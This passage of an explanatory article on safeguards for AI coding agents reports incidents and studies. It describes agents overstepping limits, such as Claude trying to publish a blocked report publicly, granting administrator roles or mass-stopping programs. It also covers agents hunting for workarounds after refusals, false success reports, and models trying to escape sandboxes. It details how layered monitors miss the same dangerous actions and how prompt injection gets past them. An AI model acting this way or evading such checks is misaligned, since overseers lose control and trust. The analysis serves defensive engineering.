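Conventional automation can also delete what a live service depends on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this happened on 19 October 2025 to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Customers' programs reach DynamoDB through an endpoint, a name that DNS, the internet's directory system, translates into network addresses.

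1. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produced plans listing the addresses behind each endpoint. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans.
2. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
3. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan to every endpoint and started a clean-up of old plans.
4. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan for the main regional endpoint with its old one.
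5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one, and the endpoint lost all its addresses.

The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers did it by hand. For nearly three hours, programs could not make new connections to DynamoDB through that endpoint. Customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until the following afternoon.

As in the reported Kiro deletion, a program with valid permissions deleted something that customers were using. The Enactors made their updates in transactions, which worked as designed, but a transaction doesn't prevent a complete and consistent update to the wrong plan. AWS responded with ordinary engineering measures, switching off the automation worldwide and promising to fix the timing fault and add protections against applying incorrect plans before switching it on again.

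This supports Amazon's claim that such accidents don't require AI. But the DynamoDB fault was a fixed sequence in a program, so engineers could trace and remove it. A single check to stop the clean-up from deleting the active plan would have prevented the outage. An agent composes its commands during the task, so blocking one bad deletion does not remove the cause of the next. A team would need a similar check for everything the agent can reach.

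### The case for controls made for agents

The agencies that recommend existing frameworks also concede that rules designed for people do not always transfer well to agents. In one of their examples, an agent that installs software patches can write to every file on a company's computers. Somebody outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, although the requester had no right to delete them. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. Checking only the agent's permissions can't catch it, but also checking the requester's could.

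Some researchers conclude that fixed permissions are unsuitable. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a proposal to judge each request by its circumstances and to allow responses between full approval and refusal, such as providing a file with the sensitive parts removed.

Agents also interpret vague requests, look for another route after a refusal, and act faster than people can read. Conventional automation often acts that fast too, as the DynamoDB outage showed, but it doesn't choose its own steps from a sentence in English. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that judging one action at a time is no longer enough, because acceptable steps can add up to an outcome nobody would approve.

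Controls that interpret language are less predictable than the ones they supplement. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review, compared with traditional security systems, "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". A permission rule produces the same result for the same command every time. A model can take into account what the user asked for, but it may be manipulated or judge wrongly. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that AI guardrails are suggestions, not hard boundaries. This is accurate for written instructions. Auto mode's denials are firmer because the harness enforces them, but a model still decides what to deny.

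### The case for a trustworthy model

Trębacz and colleagues say the aim should be agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees, but add, "We do not live in that future today." In a footnote, they suggest that this "far future" might begin as soon as late 2026.

Commenting on OpenAI's long-running model, Zvi Mowshowitz of the newsletter thezvi rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to escape their sandboxes and get better at it. He thinks limited releases can help a company find the underlying problem, but that repeatedly patching symptoms leads to a worse failure later.

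The tests with planted instructions give this position some support. Claude's models resisted more attacks with permission checks off than GPT-5.6 Sol did with a second model as approver, so a model's own resistance made more difference than the approver. OpenAI also reports that training its long-running model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer sessions, but gives no figures.

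Other evidence suggests that a better model would solve only part of the problem. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the harness had a larger effect than the model on how often agents overstepped. Employees also work under controls. Middleton's engineers would have no direct access to production, and Amazon's peer review covers people. An agent with an employee's judgement might no longer need a second model to check its commands, but the company would still want backups, narrow credentials and a reviewer.

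These failures also differ in scale. When one engineer misapplies a deployment rule, the company only has to correct that engineer, but when a model misapplies it, every session that uses the model may repeat the mistake on the same day.

### Matching failures with controls

No trial seems to have compared strict ordinary controls with the same controls plus agent-specific ones, so the table is inferred from the incidents and experiments rather than measured.

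| Failure | Ordinary control that would stop it | Ordinary control that would miss it | What an agent-specific control adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed command | The error message | Rarely a problem | Little |
| Faulty code | Independent tests, a canary release | A sandbox, since the fault is inside the project | A model reviewer, which may share the author's mistake |
| Wrong diagnosis | A test that reproduces the original fault | Tests of other features | An undo agent that reverses repairs that make things worse |
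| Misread request | Acceptance by the person who asked | A merge rule that requires only passing tests | A question or a plan before the work starts |
| Violated constraint | A permission rule, if the constraint has a fixed form | A log, which only records the violation | A classifier that takes "don't push" from the conversation |
| Overeager action | A narrow credential, a closed network | A password check, since the password is valid | An approver that compares the action with the request |
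| Wrong target | Separate accounts for test and production | A rule about the command's text | A trial run that lists what the command changes |
| False report of success | A build server that runs the tests itself | A progress report that the agent fills in | A monitor that compares the report with the tool results |
| Prompt injection | A closed network, no secrets within reach | A log-in check, since the agent has a genuine account | A scan for planted text, and an approver that never receives it |
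| Misaligned model | The same limits, and a second person's approval | A check that the model can predict and avoid | Monitors of reasoning and of whole trajectories |

Ordinary controls would have prevented each of the three best-documented incidents: separate databases at Replit, a narrower role at AWS, and a narrower token or a delayed deletion for PocketOS. Similar controls would have stopped or limited three actions that Anthropic says auto mode blocked inside the company. In the first, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A network limit would have prevented that. A cloud policy that bars the agent's account from granting administrator roles would have stopped the second. A cap on how many programs one session can stop would have limited the third, a mass shutdown of programs on a cluster.

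These incidents may make ordinary controls look more effective than they are, because harm within an agent's legitimate permissions is less likely to make the news than a loss in which a basic safeguard was missing. Suppose a developer has two jobs on a cluster, one abandoned and one three days into a calculation, and asks the agent to cancel "the stale one". Per-user permissions protect colleagues' jobs but allow the agent to cancel either of the developer's own. Distinguishing between those two jobs requires a control that interprets the request.

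Unfortunately, agent-specific controls are also weakest at judging what the user has agreed to. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined were misjudgements of consent, and the classifier did poorly on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests. Controls that can interpret requests are therefore needed, but current ones only partly meet that need.

### A constraint that a program can check

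A database commits a transaction only if the data satisfy its constraints, which a program can check, but deciding whether the user authorised an action requires judgement. Sun and colleagues require an agentic transaction to preserve all "semantic invariants", but somebody has to define them for each task. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, tests changes against the agent's authority, the organisation's policy and the user's intent. A program can compare an action with a list of permitted operations or forbidden destinations, but it has no comparable list for intent unless the user supplies one.

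The best reply is that databases never checked intent either, since a clerk's mistyped transfer commits like any other. An employee who gets a vague instruction also has to guess. Teams can still turn part of the intent into a constraint. If a user names two branches for deletion, the harness can compare the deleted branches with those names and restore any others. STRATUS does not consider intent. According to Kang and colleagues, it commits or aborts a repair based on a single severity number.

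This reply works when someone can list the intended changes beforehand or measure the result. It doesn't work for a request like "get the deployment working again", where the user may not know what has to change. The team then has to rely on a person's or a model's judgement, or restrict the agent to reversible changes. Cordon's designers promise database-like rollback only for local state that Cordon can recover. They treat a message that has already been sent as a matter for audit or compensation.

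### Harm without an error

A circuit breaker counts failed calls, and it may count a deletion the user never wanted as a success. Harmful commands that people run usually succeed too, and ordinary systems can also fail without triggering their safeguards. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass an account-data system whenever that system's responses were unsuccessful. During the DynamoDB outage, the system returned invalid responses instead, so the bypass didn't start and customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours.

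When a failure produces no errors, engineers can still measure its effects. The same outage disrupted load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. Health checks failed for servers that were working, and automatic failover then took healthy capacity out of service. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failing health checks trigger a failover, and the limit applies even if the health checks are wrong.

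The equivalent for an agent is a cap on how much it can delete or change in a session. A cap doesn't help when a single deletion causes a disaster, as it did at PocketOS, so a team also needs to require approval for such actions or delay them long enough for somebody to cancel them.

### A target to compare with

Drift detection compares a running system with a declared configuration, but a task written in prose specifies very little of that configuration. A tool asked to "make the test server stop running out of disk space" could reasonably switch to a bigger disk, add a clean-up script or change the logging settings.

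Teams can address this by writing the declaration before the agent starts. Amazon's Kiro encourages a similar practice called spec-driven development, in which the user and the agent agree on the software's behaviour and design before any code exists. TechTarget reports that Kiro has since added specifications for fixing a bug without changing too much else. For the disk problem, the developer might approve a two-line declaration that the test server's disk grows from 20 to 40 GB and that nothing else changes. If a program later finds a bigger disk and a newly opened network port, it can report the port regardless of why the agent opened it.

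The declaration can be wrong, though. If an agent misreads a request and drafts the declaration from that misreading, its work will match the declaration and the comparison won't reveal the mistake. A person has to read the declaration, as Claude Code's users seem to do with its plans. A declaration can also go out of date. Cornwall said that changes to requirements after the first demonstration had been a problem with Kiro, and that it still needs to update the design when requirements change and the requirements when the design changes. Tickets written for human engineers are often just as vague, but an engineer is more likely to know which changes the team would object to.

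### Refusals that start a search

When an ordinary component can't complete a request, it repeats the request, reports an error or stops. The delayed Enactor, for example, retried the same update until it succeeded. An agent may try something different, which is often what its user wants. In Davidovich and colleagues' strictest environment, an agent that couldn't reach the usual site for R packages could install the same packages from another site on the allowed list. Trying alternatives becomes dangerous when the user or the company wouldn't accept the one the agent chooses, as when Claude tried to publish the report.

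People also work around restrictions. Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by Codex's limits switch to full access or save rules that allow every command beginning with `python`. They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts off. Intruders also try one route after another, and security engineers have long built systems to withstand them.

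Controls designed to stop an intruder should therefore work better against persistent agents than controls designed to catch honest mistakes. If an agent's network access is blocked, it stays blocked however many times the agent tries to connect. A deployment check that can be skipped, or a scanner that looks for passwords in a familiar format, is a reminder that works only if whoever triggers it stops to think. Persistent agents treat such reminders as obstacles to get around, so a team should find out which of its safeguards are only reminders. It should also forbid effects, such as sending code outside the company, rather than individual commands that produce them.

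Repeated denials are useful evidence of what an agent is trying to do. An agent that tries five different ways to reach a blocked server may be working towards something its user should know about, whereas an ordinary service may fail a hundred times just because it has lost its connection. OpenAI stops a Codex session after repeated denials, partly to keep the agent from learning how to game its reviewer.

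### Whether layers fail independently

Teams combine these controls in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets through all n layers with probability

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

If two layers each miss 10% of cases and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second layer misses half of what the first one missed, the pair misses 5%, and if both miss the same cases, the second adds nothing. The independence assumption matters more as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates a one-in-ten-billion chance of failure for a set of safety techniques, assuming that they fail independently.

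*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested the assumption on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of Anthropic's models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
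| The rules and one of those models | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts these results into the number of independent layers that would do equally well:

n = ln P / ln g

P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Each of the two models missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, and both missed the same 29, so n = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560), or about 1.32. The second model therefore added the equivalent of about a third of a layer. For the rules and the model together, n was 2.06. Changing the vendor helped little, since n was only 1.26 to 1.43 for pairs that included a DeepSeek model.

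It is unclear why the models miss the same actions. Some actions may be hard for any model to judge, which explains between 32% and 62% of the excess, depending on the method. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes shared blind spots to what models have in common, and cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, better models will miss less but also be less useful as checks on one another. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that a trick that works on one agent may also work on a second, so attackers could exploit the overlap.

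Yang's result does not show that rules work in general. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services and build systems, a field nobody had written rules for. Adding rules for that field cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that three models together had missed. The data show no link between the errors of rules and models, but they can't rule one out because Yang's stricter test for independence failed. Yang also did not test attackers who adapt to the defences, and someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them.

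Counting escalation to a person as a catch can make a layer look better than it is. One model in the study missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if escalations counted as catches, and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is correct only if the person then refuses the action, and Anthropic's paid testers usually approved.

Those testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those that it allowed. Some dangerous commands are evidently hard for both people and the model to recognize, so human review added the least protection against the commands that the model missed.

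Two safeguards may be less likely to fail together if they receive different information. Anthropic's scanner checks tool results for planted text, while its classifier never receives those results and judges only the action. Anthropic expects defeating both to be much harder than defeating either alone. In the prompt-injection tests it commissioned, none of the 720 attempts succeeded with both running, but almost none succeeded without them either, so the tests can't show how much protection the pair adds.

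Ordinary layers can share a cause of failure too. AWS ran its three Enactors in separate groups of data centres so that one could fail without the others. But all three worked from the same plans, and after the deletion none could apply a new plan. PocketOS lost access to its data and its backups because a single request could delete the volume that gave access to both.

A team can measure how often its controls miss the same commands by testing each one on the same 200 dangerous commands in an isolated copy of its systems. If two controls each miss 20 and their errors are unrelated, about 2 commands should get past both. If 12 do, the second control is catching only 8 of the 20 that the first missed, and the team should examine the 12 that both missed before it adds a third.
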